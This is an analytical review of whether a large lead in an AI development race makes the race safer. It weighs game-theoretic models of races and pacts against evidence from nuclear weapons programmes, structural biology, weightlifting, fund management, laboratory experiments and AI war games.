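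Even a system that its owners fully controlled could do great harm by concentrating power. The few people in charge of it, whether they ran a company, a government project or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would make a coup much more likely to succeed. They add that a race makes oversight harder because it rewards speed and secrecy. Aschenbrenner wants an American lead partly to prevent permanent totalitarian rule, but Rendall and colleagues respond that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator inside the United States.

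This risk depends on who has the lead. If several American companies are close together and all far ahead of China, none of them can easily dominate the others. If one company is far ahead of everyone, it has more time to be careful about safety, but its competitors can do less to limit its power. Laws and outside supervision could partly make up for this, but they would have to be in place before the leading company or government became too powerful to supervise.

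Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence at all. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back too.

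The scores are based on the assumption that even the winner of a race does badly, because it risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. A government that expected a safe win might score racing alone at 12 instead of 2, and would then race even if it was sure that its rival would hold back. A state with a wide lead is the most likely to be that confident, so its lead could make it less willing to accept an agreement.

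### The case for a large, visible lead

There are also good reasons to think a large lead would keep the peace. Besides the commitment problem, Fearon's 1995 article explains how states can go to war because they have different information and disagree about who would win. Rendall and colleagues fear this with AI, because nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and a country may not know that its rival has already hacked its systems. A lead that both sides could see would make it harder for the laggard to overestimate its chances. Sarah Kreps, in an essay in the same collection as Fearon's, similarly argues that faster progress towards AGI could improve stability by making the situation clearer. But if visible evidence of a lead also shows that the gap is growing fast, it can encourage a preventive war while preventing one caused by miscalculation.

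A large lead can also give a government a reason to wait. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence now, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. The government considers either result equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. If a longer lead cut the second risk to 5%, the government would do better to wait. This simple version of the usual argument for a lead works because the government cares only about survival. A government that also wanted to dominate its rival might go ahead even at 5%.

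Supporters of a lead also expect it to help in negotiations. Aschenbrenner thinks China would accept American terms once it saw that it would lose. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack, and could then either intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable losses. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a strong position to make AI safer.

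The commitment problem also makes his offer less attractive. The United States would make its promises when China could no longer punish it for breaking them. China could more easily trust a deal made earlier, while it still had some leverage, though the United States would probably have to concede more.

China may not need deterring. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is racing to build superintelligence, so an obvious American effort to discourage it by getting far ahead might instead prompt it to start.

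### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager work out when two states would keep a pact in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard shows restraint in return. They model two states researching AI. Each ordinary discovery brings a steady benefit, and any new discovery by the leader might be "transformative AI", which ends the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

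Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to acting without an agreement, which may mean an all-out race. The leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents, while the laggard gets new technology without paying for the research.

Whether the pact is possible depends partly on the benefit of ordinary discoveries. Stafford and Trager show that if this benefit is at or below a threshold, α* (alpha star), a wide enough gap can keep the laggard out of the race, with or without shared knowledge. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. If the benefit is above α*, a very wide gap alone can't keep the laggard out, because the laggard gains from research however far behind it is, and a leader that is far enough ahead won't compensate it for stopping.

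A pact may still work at an intermediate gap, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks" effect. Their Proposition 2 says that this happens if four conditions hold together:

- The chance of making an ordinary discovery in each period is high enough.
- The benefit of each ordinary discovery is in a middle range that starts no lower than α*.
- The chance that any given discovery leads to transformative AI is low enough.
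- The total stakes, meaning the winner's gain plus the loser's loss, are high enough.

The pact can then hold if the starting gap G lies between two thresholds, G′ ≤ G ≤ G″, where G′ is at least 1. At any other gap, both states race until one of them reaches transformative AI.

In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a leader that keeps it secret, or 0.45 to each state if they share it. The winner of the race gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Each state then has these preferences:

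| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prefers to race | Prefers the pact | Race |
| 2 | Prefers the pact | Prefers the pact | Pact |
| 3 or more | Prefers the pact | Prefers to race | Race |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind would refuse the pact because it still has a good chance of winning. When the gap is three discoveries, the leader would refuse because it has too little fear of losing to give away half the value of its older discoveries. If the loser's loss falls from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would refuse at every gap because it has less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier, by making the leader willing to give away that value in exchange for a certain win.

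This counts against a plan to get as far ahead as possible and negotiate afterwards. But if the laggard's research is likely to cause serious accidents, the leader has reason to pay it to stop, however far behind the laggard is. That could apply to AI if the laggard is careless and a disaster would harm everyone.

Stafford and Trager also explain why paying the laggard to stop its research might not work. If the laggard stopped and received money but no technology, the gap would keep growing until the leader no longer needed to pay. A laggard that foresaw this might refuse the deal from the beginning. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to restart the race, so the leader continues to have a reason to keep its word. In some versions of the model, the pact holds even if one side can't see whether the other is cheating.

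Stafford and Trager named the bargain after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps carry out a similar one over nuclear technology. When the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s, several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade refused to give up that option without something in return. The 1968 treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as a case of an intermediate gap, since those countries were close enough to worry the superpowers but far enough behind to accept a deal. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though about 40 could build them. But the treaty's effect is hard to isolate, because alliances also discouraged countries from building weapons, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek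 a bomb.

AI may be harder to divide into safe and dangerous kinds than nuclear technology. A reactor can't be used as a bomb, but the methods that improve a medical or coding assistant may also bring a developer closer to transformative AI. The leader would have to find discoveries to share that would satisfy the laggard without helping it win.

The draft also leaves out conflict and sabotage, an omission that matters most at the end of the race. While it lasts, the pact stops the gap from widening, which removes the usual motive for a preventive attack. But when the leader reaches transformative AI, it doesn't share that discovery, and the laggard suffers the full loss of being second. A laggard that could see this coming and was able to attack would face the commitment problem again. To prevent that, the pact would also have to limit what the leader could do with transformative AI, and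 the laggard would need some way to enforce the limit after losing the race.

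## Earlier races in nuclear weapons, science and sport

Formal models show what follows from their assumptions, but testing those assumptions requires evidence from real races. The race to build nuclear weapons had the stakes closest to those of an AI race. Scientists and athletes compete for much less, but there are thousands of such contests, so it is easier to separate the effect of competition from other factors.

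### A rival that had already given up

The Americans had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. According to HistoryNet, German physicists began uranium research two years before the Americans, and after Allied raids Germany quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for one type of reactor. But by the end of 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme. The leaders of the Manhattan Project still feared that Germany would build a bomb first. For about two years they had a long lead but didn't know it, so it gave them no reason to relax.

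General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up the Alsos mission to find out how far the Germans had got with atomic weapons. Its soldiers and scientists moved into Europe with the Allied armies, seizing papers, equipment and physicists. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, who later recalled that documents found in Strasbourg in November 1944 proved Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. By the following spring, the mission had seen enough of Germany to be certain of this.

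The work didn't slow down. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, eight months after the discovery in Strasbourg and ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than in the months after the surrender. By then the project had other reasons to hurry. The war with Japan continued, and President Truman wanted the test result in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam.

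One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, did act as the argument for a lead would predict. He had joined the project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical account, quotes him as saying that he resigned as soon as he learned, towards the end of 1944, that the Germans had abandoned their project. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Many of his colleagues probably never heard what Alsos had found. A summary of an interview with him at Digital Commonwealth says that American authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. This is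 one man's memory after forty years, but it fits the fact that the project's leaders already had other uses for the bomb when Germany, the first rival, dropped out.

This is evidence against the assumption that a leader will slow down once it no longer fears being overtaken. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the project's leaders weren't choosing between a quick bomb and one that was less likely to cause a shared disaster. They had faced such a choice in 1942, when some of the physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations and concluded that it could not. Arthur Compton, who led the work on plutonium, later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. His enmity was therefore below 1 even towards Nazi Germany, at a time when he thought Germany might be ahead. A close race didn't stop the physicists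 from checking, but the check took a few people only a short time and didn't delay the project.

### Four years of American monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American officials had expected this lead to last longer. Groves had spoken of as much as twenty years, and in July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. They had made the opposite mistake with their previous rival, whose progress they overestimated. They also didn't know how much the Soviet project had gained from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb was an extreme case of drafting, since it closely copied the American plutonium design.

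During the monopoly, the United States didn't build weapons as fast as it could. Many scientists left Los Alamos after the war, and the stockpile was only 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. After the Soviet test, Truman announced in January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead, over the objections of the government's scientific advisers, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952. This supports the claim that a leader slows down when it is far ahead and speeds up when a rival catches up. But much of the slowdown came from demobilisation after the war, and Congress and the armed forces had not set the time aside for safety.

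Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State, provides better evidence about safety. In 1945 it released more than half a million curies of radioactive iodine into the air, largely because it processed uranium fuel soon after taking it out of the reactors. Over the next few years, the plant let the fuel cool for longer, so more of the iodine decayed before processing, and the releases fell steeply. This delayed the plutonium, but delays were easier to accept after the war. In December 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test, Hanford deliberately released several thousand curies of iodine in one night as part of an experiment in detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The United States was still ahead, but renewed competition had given it a new reason to put the people living nearby at risk.

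The United States also tried to negotiate from its lead. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was in operation. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. That December, ten countries voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstention in practice ended it.

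The offer had the same weakness as the one Aschenbrenner would make to China. The Soviet Union would have had to stop first and trust the United States to disarm later. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb and the Soviets would not. A complete American monopoly on the bomb was not enough to get this agreement, but the failure doesn't prove that a leader can't get one. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and he might well have refused any terms.

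Some Americans proposed using the monopoly to attack potential rivals. In early 1946 Groves argued that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to make nuclear weapons before it became a threat. In 1950 Truman publicly rejected preventive war, and the Air Force suspended a general who had advocated it. This is the classic case in theories of preventive war, where a stronger state is tempted to attack a rising rival before the rival catches up. The United States had good practical reasons to hold back, including its small stockpile and a Soviet army that could have overrun much of western Europe. Stalin had no way to strike the American plants, so the peace of those years is little evidence of how a laggard would behave if it could easily sabotage the leader, for example through a cyberattack on a data centre.

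### What the Soviet programme risked

The Soviet Union made its plutonium at Mayak, a secret complex in the Urals that started its first reactor in June 1948. Dose records that became public at the end of the Soviet period show that reactor workers received an average radiation dose of about 0.94 sieverts in 1949, and workers at the plant that separated the plutonium averaged about 1.13 sieverts in 1951. These averages were around fifty times a common annual limit for nuclear workers today, 0.02 sieverts. Workers at Hanford averaged a few hundredths of a sievert over their whole careers, less than a Mayak reactor worker typically received in a month of 1949.

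Mayak also put its liquid waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank. Between 1949 and 1956 it discharged about 76 million cubic metres of waste containing some 2.7 million curies of radioactivity. About 28,000 people lived along the banks, and the authorities eventually moved around 7,500 of them. Hanford also discharged waste into the Columbia River and into the air and soil. But the Columbia is far larger, and much of Hanford's radioactivity decayed within hours or days, while the waste in the Techa included strontium and caesium that remain dangerous for decades.

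The Soviet Union looks like the desperate laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, but the timing fits only loosely. Most of the radioactivity entered the Techa in 1950 and 1951, after the first Soviet test, and the separation workers' worst year was 1951. The Soviet Union still had far fewer weapons than the United States, so it had a reason to hurry, but it didn't become noticeably more careful once it had closed the most important part of the gap. Its political system probably explains much of the difference from Hanford. A government that used prison labour and kept the villagers in ignorance might have accepted these doses even in a race it was winning.

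The harm also fell mostly on Soviet citizens, whereas in models of AI races the laggard's risk-taking endangers the leader too. A government willing to poison its own workers to catch up seems unlikely to worry more about foreigners. But it might be more careful with a technology that, unlike plutonium doses and river pollution, threatened the government itself.

### Rushed work in structural biology

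There have been only a few nuclear races, and each took place alongside a war or between very different governments. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 projects in a single field, structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The database records when each team collected its data and when it deposited the result. It also scores each structure's quality by objective measures, such as how sharp the data are and how well the proposed shape fits them.

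In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist chooses m, how long to work on a project before publishing. The scientist tries to maximise

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b].

The first factor discounts later rewards at rate r. P is the project's potential importance, and Q(m) is its quality. The last part is the scientist's expected share of the credit, where π is the chance of finishing first, a is the winner's share and b is the smaller share for coming second. More time raises Q(m) but lowers π. Important projects attract more competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will do their most important work in the greatest hurry and with the least care.

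To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how important each project looked before anyone had finished it. They predicted each structure's citations from facts that scientists knew in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers had already been written about it. Teams working on structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were over 60% more likely than those at the 10th to be in a race that ended with two finished versions of the same protein. They also took about two and a half months (11%) less, and the quality of their structures was about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower.

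Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins are just harder to work out. When they controlled for protein size, a strong predictor of quality, the quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. Most of the gap also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing important topics can't entirely explain it.

Their most useful comparison is with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to fill in the map of known protein shapes. These groups had much less interest in being first. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories. If important proteins were harder for some hidden reason, both kinds of team should have suffered equally. Hill and Stein's estimates imply these differences between the more important structures and the less important ones:

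| Team | Change in working time | Change in quality (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.65 lower |
| Structural genomics groups | 2 months longer | 0.26 lower |

The genomics groups, which had less reason to race, spent extra time on important proteins, and the quality of their work fell much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of group, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the genomics groups may have felt some competition too. The two kinds of group did work of similar quality on the least important proteins, where hardly anyone was racing.

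Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they asked structural biologists to imagine a project and told a random subset that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing. Among the 309 who replied, those told about a rival expected to spend 11 months on the project, while the others expected to spend 17 months. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in several sciences found that competition shortened the expected time in every field.

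The effect on care was much smaller. The survey listed six precautions, such as repeating the main experiment and reviewing the computer code, and a likely rival reduced the score for these by only 3.4%. The reduction was 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiment and running extra ones. Scientists may be reluctant to admit that they skip checks, and the questions didn't measure how thoroughly they would do each one. Still, with six more months, scientists reported only slightly more of the listed precautions. If AI developers behave the same way, a leader with more time might spend most of it on things other than safety tests.

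The study measures the intensity of competition rather than the distance between rivals. Scientists in this field usually can't see how far their competitors have got, and Hill and Stein's model assumes that nobody can visibly pull ahead. The model implies that scientists take longer if they expect rivals to have started at very different times, because a month's delay is then less likely to change who finishes first, but Hill and Stein don't test that prediction. Their results support the second step of the argument for a lead, that fear of a rival reduces care. They don't show how either rival would respond to learning that one was a year ahead of the other.

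Surprisingly small stakes were also enough to make scientists hurry. An earlier paper by Hill and Stein, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that winners get more attention but losers still get a share of the credit. Teams that came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If a modest loss of credit is enough to lower quality, AI developers who expect the winner to gain a vast market or military dominance should feel much more pressure. But AI developers might also be more careful because they fear causing a catastrophe, which a scientist who publishes a poor structure doesn't risk.

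Other scientists can also repair rushed work later. Hill and Stein found that improved versions eventually recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. A better structure usually needs a new experiment, and they estimate that these repairs, at about $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Developers can repair many faults in AI systems after release too, at much lower cost. The argument about leads mostly concerns faults that would do irreversible damage before developers could repair them.

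### Weightlifters who are just behind

Weightlifters, unlike the structural biologists, know their exact position relative to their rivals. A competition has six rounds, three for each of two kinds of lift, and a public board shows every attempt. Before each lift, the athlete announces a weight. A heavier weight brings a higher score if the lift succeeds, but the athlete is more likely to fail and gain nothing. The announced weight therefore shows how much risk the athlete intends to take, whether or not the lift succeeds.

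*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) analysed 41,550 attempts at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. It compared the same athlete at different points in the same competition, so the results don't just reflect stronger athletes tending to be ahead.

Risk-taking was lowest for the leader, rose to a peak in sixth place and then declined. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than the same athlete would have in first, which is about half the usual increase from one round to the next. Athletes took no more risk than leaders did by eleventh to seventeenth place, depending on the estimation method. Between neighbouring places, risk-taking rose most from first to second and from third to fourth. Fourth is the first place without a medal, so an athlete there has little to lose and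 a lot to gain.

This pattern is what one would expect from Stafford and colleagues' comparison with runners, but the added risk is small. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so an athlete in sixth place accepts roughly two more failures in every hundred lifts.

Rank isn't the same as distance, since second place can be 1 kg or 20 kg behind first. Genakos and Pagliero therefore also looked at the gaps to the nearest competitors. They counted a gap as wide if it was among the largest 5% at that stage, and compared the announced weights with those of athletes who had close competitors on both sides:

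| Competitor just above | Competitor just below | Announced weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close | Far | 1.2 kg higher |
| Far | Close | 1.2 kg lower |
| Far | Far | No significant difference |

A wide gap to the competitor above made athletes more cautious if someone was close behind them, because they had a place to defend and little hope of gaining one. This supports the idea that a large enough lead discourages whoever is behind. But the effect may depend on a third competitor. A country far behind in a two-country race has no one behind it to defend against, and athletes with wide gaps on both sides were not clearly more cautious. Athletes also took more risks when many others had similar scores.

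Leaders chose safer weights but didn't perform better. At a given weight, an athlete was at least 10% more likely to succeed from sixth place than from first. Genakos and Pagliero think the most likely reason is psychological pressure, partly because athletes also did worse at the most prestigious competitions. They found that fatigue from heavier lifts explained very little of the difference. A leading AI developer may also be under pressure from investors, governments and the public, but we can only guess whether that would cause a large organisation to make more mistakes.

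The main reason to doubt that this applies to AI is that a failed lift harms only the lifter. The athletes' choices show that people who are narrowly behind will accept worse odds for themselves, but not that they would risk killing everyone in the hall.

The pattern doesn't appear in every sport either. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams in a two-stage contest. Theory predicts that the trailing team will take more risks in the second stage, that leaders will try harder after an early success, and that they will sabotage their rivals to protect a lead. The data supported none of these predictions.

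### Fund managers at mid-year

Fund managers also compete by rank, because investors move money to the funds with the best results for the year. A manager who is behind in June might buy riskier shares to try to catch up by December. If this fails, the investors bear most of the loss, so fund management resembles AI more closely than weightlifting does.

Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks tested this in 1996 with monthly returns from 334 American growth funds between 1976 and 1991. They found that funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility (how much their returns swing up and down) more over the rest of the year than funds that were ahead. Genakos and Pagliero cite this result and a similar one from 1997 by Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison as evidence that laggards take more risk.

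In 2001 Jeffrey Busse repeated the test on 230 funds using daily returns, which measure volatility much more precisely than six monthly figures can. He found no sign that the funds that were behind increased their risk more than the others. He traced the earlier result to a statistical bias that arises when a fund's return on one day is correlated with its return on the next.

Later work suggests that how much risk trailing managers take depends on what they stand to lose. Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele reported in 2009 that managers who were behind at mid-year took more risk than the leaders when markets were rising and jobs were safe, but less when markets had fallen and managers were more likely to be dismissed. A trailing AI company might also become more cautious if one public failure could drive away its investors, and more reckless if it expected to go bankrupt unless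 it caught up.

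## Laboratory experiments, war games and scenarios

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who starts ahead, which nobody could do with nuclear programmes or fund managers. Economists have run several experiments in which people compete for a prize by spending money on research. Players usually compete hardest when they are level or nearly level. But in the experiment that shows most clearly how leaders behave, the leaders slowed down much less than theory predicted, partly because the players behind them did not give up.

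### Leaders who barely slow down

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 two-player races with 94 people in Montreal. In each round, both players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which added that many points to their knowledge and cost them 0, 0.2 or 0.8. If both made some effort, each gained an extra point from the other's work. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize of 20, and players who got there in the same round split it. Some pairs started level, while in others one player started two or four points ahead. Each player could see everything the other had done.

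In theory, two players who start level should both make the maximum effort, finishing in six rounds and keeping 5.2 each after costs. If one player starts two points ahead, the other should give up at once. The leader can then choose the cheaper low effort, finish in 14 rounds and keep 17.2. A two-point lead should therefore more than double the length of the race, providing the kind of extra time that supporters of a lead hope for.

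The average efforts were in the predicted order, but much closer together. "Long" races here started at or near 0 points and "short" races at or near 8:

| Position at the start of a round | Predicted effort | Effort in long races | Effort in short races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Leaders made only 11% to 12% less effort than level players, although theory predicts a 50% reduction. Players who were behind still made about half as much effort as level players, even though the player who started ahead won about 95% of the time. The theory's predictions for leaders and followers apply to gaps of two points or more, but these averages include rounds with a gap of one, so the comparison is slightly biased against the theory. Still, a leader had a reason to keep working if the rival hadn't quit.

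Leaders didn't relax more as their leads grew, either. Kassab and Xie estimated the effect of the gap while controlling for who was ahead and whether both players had invested in the previous round. Each extra point of lead went with 0.017 more effort, a tiny increase. (The estimate covers leaders and followers together, so it can't rule out a small drop among leaders alone.)

The differences between positions mostly grew in the second half of each session, as players learned to play closer to the predicted strategy. This makes the result harder to apply to AI, where the managers are experienced but nobody has run this particular race before.

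An older experiment fits the theory less well. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the patent-race model of Harris and Vickers, in which the leader should invest more than the follower and tend to pull away. Leaders in the experiment didn't invest more than followers, unless the followers were a long way behind, and the race didn't come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. Level players invested more when they were nearer the end, as predicted, but Zizzo notes that people may have invested more as they made progress, whatever their position.

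In both experiments, the race ends when someone wins. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, instead had people compete for a series of prizes with no fixed end. In theory, small changes to the settings determine whether the two rivals keep competing or one becomes permanently dominant, but the players responded to those changes far less than the theory predicts. In most versions, one player ended up with an entrenched lead. Investment was highest when the rivals were close. This fits the idea that a long lead reduces the pressure to compete, though total investment can fall because the laggard gives up, the leader relaxes, or both.

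The starting gap may also affect whether rivals cooperate. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to do their research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. If AI races work the same way, a narrow gap would make an agreement easier to reach, but the agreement would be most likely to collapse when the systems are most powerful.

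### What being level is worth

How hard people compete also depends on what they earn when they are level. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, varied this in an experiment in Zurich with 86 people, mostly students. One player at a time could buy a chance of moving up a step in technology. A 20% chance cost 24 points and a 40% chance cost 96. Each round, the player ahead earned 200 points and the player behind earned nothing. Level players earned 100 each in one version of the game and nothing in the other.

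Players who were behind got an extra 30 percentage points, a simple form of drafting meant to reflect that copying a technology is easier than inventing it. The computer randomly decided whether a pair started level or apart, and the results come from first-round choices, so they can't reflect stronger players getting ahead. After each round, the game had either a 10% or an 80% chance of ending.

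The reported differences imply roughly these average investments, measured as the chance of success that players bought:

| Player | Chance that the game ends each round | Level players earn 100 each | Level players earn nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | 10% | 28% | 38% |
| Level | 80% | 21% | 27% |
| Behind | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| Behind | 80% | 26% | 15% |

When a draw was worthless, level players invested more to get ahead, while players who were behind invested less because catching up brought no immediate reward. Both effects matched the theory. As predicted, players who were behind were less discouraged in the longer game, because if they drew level they could hope to take the lead later. The theory also predicted that level players would respond more strongly in the longer game. The difference was in that direction but too small to be statistically reliable.

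For AI, the table suggests that a gap reduces competitive pressure most when developers gain little from being level. If two level developers could both do well, a laggard would try about as hard as a developer that was already level. Agreements to share the prize might therefore make a close race less intense but also encourage a distant laggard to keep competing.

Aghion and colleagues also ran a 50-round version with 118 people, in which every pair started level. Pairs were level about 10 percentage points less of the time when level players earned nothing than when they shared the leader's income. So fierce competition can produce gaps, and a gap between two AI developers doesn't necessarily mean that competitive pressure between them has been low.

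The main drawback of the 86-person experiment is that leaders couldn't invest. The rules capped the lead at one step, so a leader had nothing to gain from another step. The experiment therefore shows how a lead affects the laggard, but not whether the leader relaxes.

Laggards may also respond differently if there are several prizes. In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) compared repeated contests for small prizes with a contest for one large prize, in which earlier performance also counted. In the repeated contests, laggards tried harder than leaders who had made the same first-period effort, which Klein and Schmutzler call a revenge effect. With a single prize, falling behind intimidated them. AI companies that sell one model after another look more like contestants for repeated prizes, while a government that expects one decisive breakthrough looks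 more like a contestant for the single prize, although it may fear defeat too much to give up.

Investing heavily in any of these games isn't the same as being careless, because the player loses some money but endangers nobody. A real developer could also spend heavily on safety and speed at once. The results are evidence about the pressure to hurry, the second and third steps of the argument for a lead. They don't test the fourth step, that a leader spends its slack on safety, because players couldn't buy safety.

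### A choice between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han gave people a choice closer to the one AI developers face. In each round, two players each chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

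Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback at the end. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds ended with a 30% risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People didn't choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Their fullest estimates imply these changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe:

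| Situation | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
| --- | --- |
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 83% higher |
| One step further ahead, after both players chose Safe | 26% lower |
| One step further ahead, after the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe | 19% higher |

If a player would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, these changes would move it to 65%, 43% and 54% respectively. A lead made players more careful if they were already being careful, but seems to have slightly encouraged those who had just taken a risk to take another. The rival's behaviour mattered more than a one-step lead in either case.

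The two players moved at the same speed when they made the same choice, so a player could gain a lead only by rushing, which meant choosing Unsafe more often than its rival. A lead gained this way is the least reassuring kind. Gaining a single step took two rounds of choosing Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe. On average, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers.

That also means the researchers did not assign the gaps at random. A player who is ahead probably prefers Unsafe, which would tend to hide any calming effect of a lead. Consistent with this, the effect after two Safe choices was clearer when the researchers controlled for each player's first move, but even then it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Without that control, it was not significant (p = 0.113). This is weak support for a pattern that the researchers found after their planned tests had failed.

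Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the behaviour of players who were behind to a fear of falling behind. A simpler explanation is that only winners and tied players can suffer the setback, so a player who expects to lose has no reason to worry about it. Playing Unsafe then brings more money now and some chance of catching up, with little risk. A real competitor that was behind would be in the same position if its system was dangerous only when it won the race, as in the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues. It would have more reason to be careful if its tests could cause a disaster whether or not it won.

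In the experiment, as in weightlifting, a setback harms only the player who took the risk, so the results can't show whether a player who is behind would risk a disaster that harms both. A more useful experiment would randomly give one player a lead, make a setback cost both players their money, and let the leader use some of its lead to reduce the risk. Researchers could then compare short leads with long ones without guessing how the leader would have behaved without a lead.

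### War games

War games offer more realistic choices than these experiments but much less control over the size of the gap. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri describe one, Intelligence Rising, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Teams play governments and AI companies as AI becomes more powerful. They decide what research to pursue, what policies to adopt and whether to cooperate, and facilitators work out the consequences.

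The findings come from facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races often made the simulated world less stable. Teams reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. Unexpected crises could change the course of development, and cybersecurity was a recurring problem. The facilitators concluded that good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete.

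This supports Amodei's view that companies and countries need to coordinate, but it is weak evidence about how the size of a lead affects safety. The players' decisions determined the gaps in each game, and no group replayed the same crisis with a lead of two years instead of two months. If a leading team neglected safety, a facilitator couldn't tell whether it did so because its lead was too short, because its members liked winning, or because the rules made safety research look unrewarding.

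The same people designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results, so their beliefs about AI could affect all three. Intelligence Rising has belonged since 2024 to a British charity that uses such games to raise awareness of AI risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose that facilitators received a fixed fee for games with paying clients, though roughly half the games were unpaid. Their observations may still be accurate, but a player who knows that a game is about the dangers of AI may behave more carefully than a real chief executive, or may race on purpose to see what happens.

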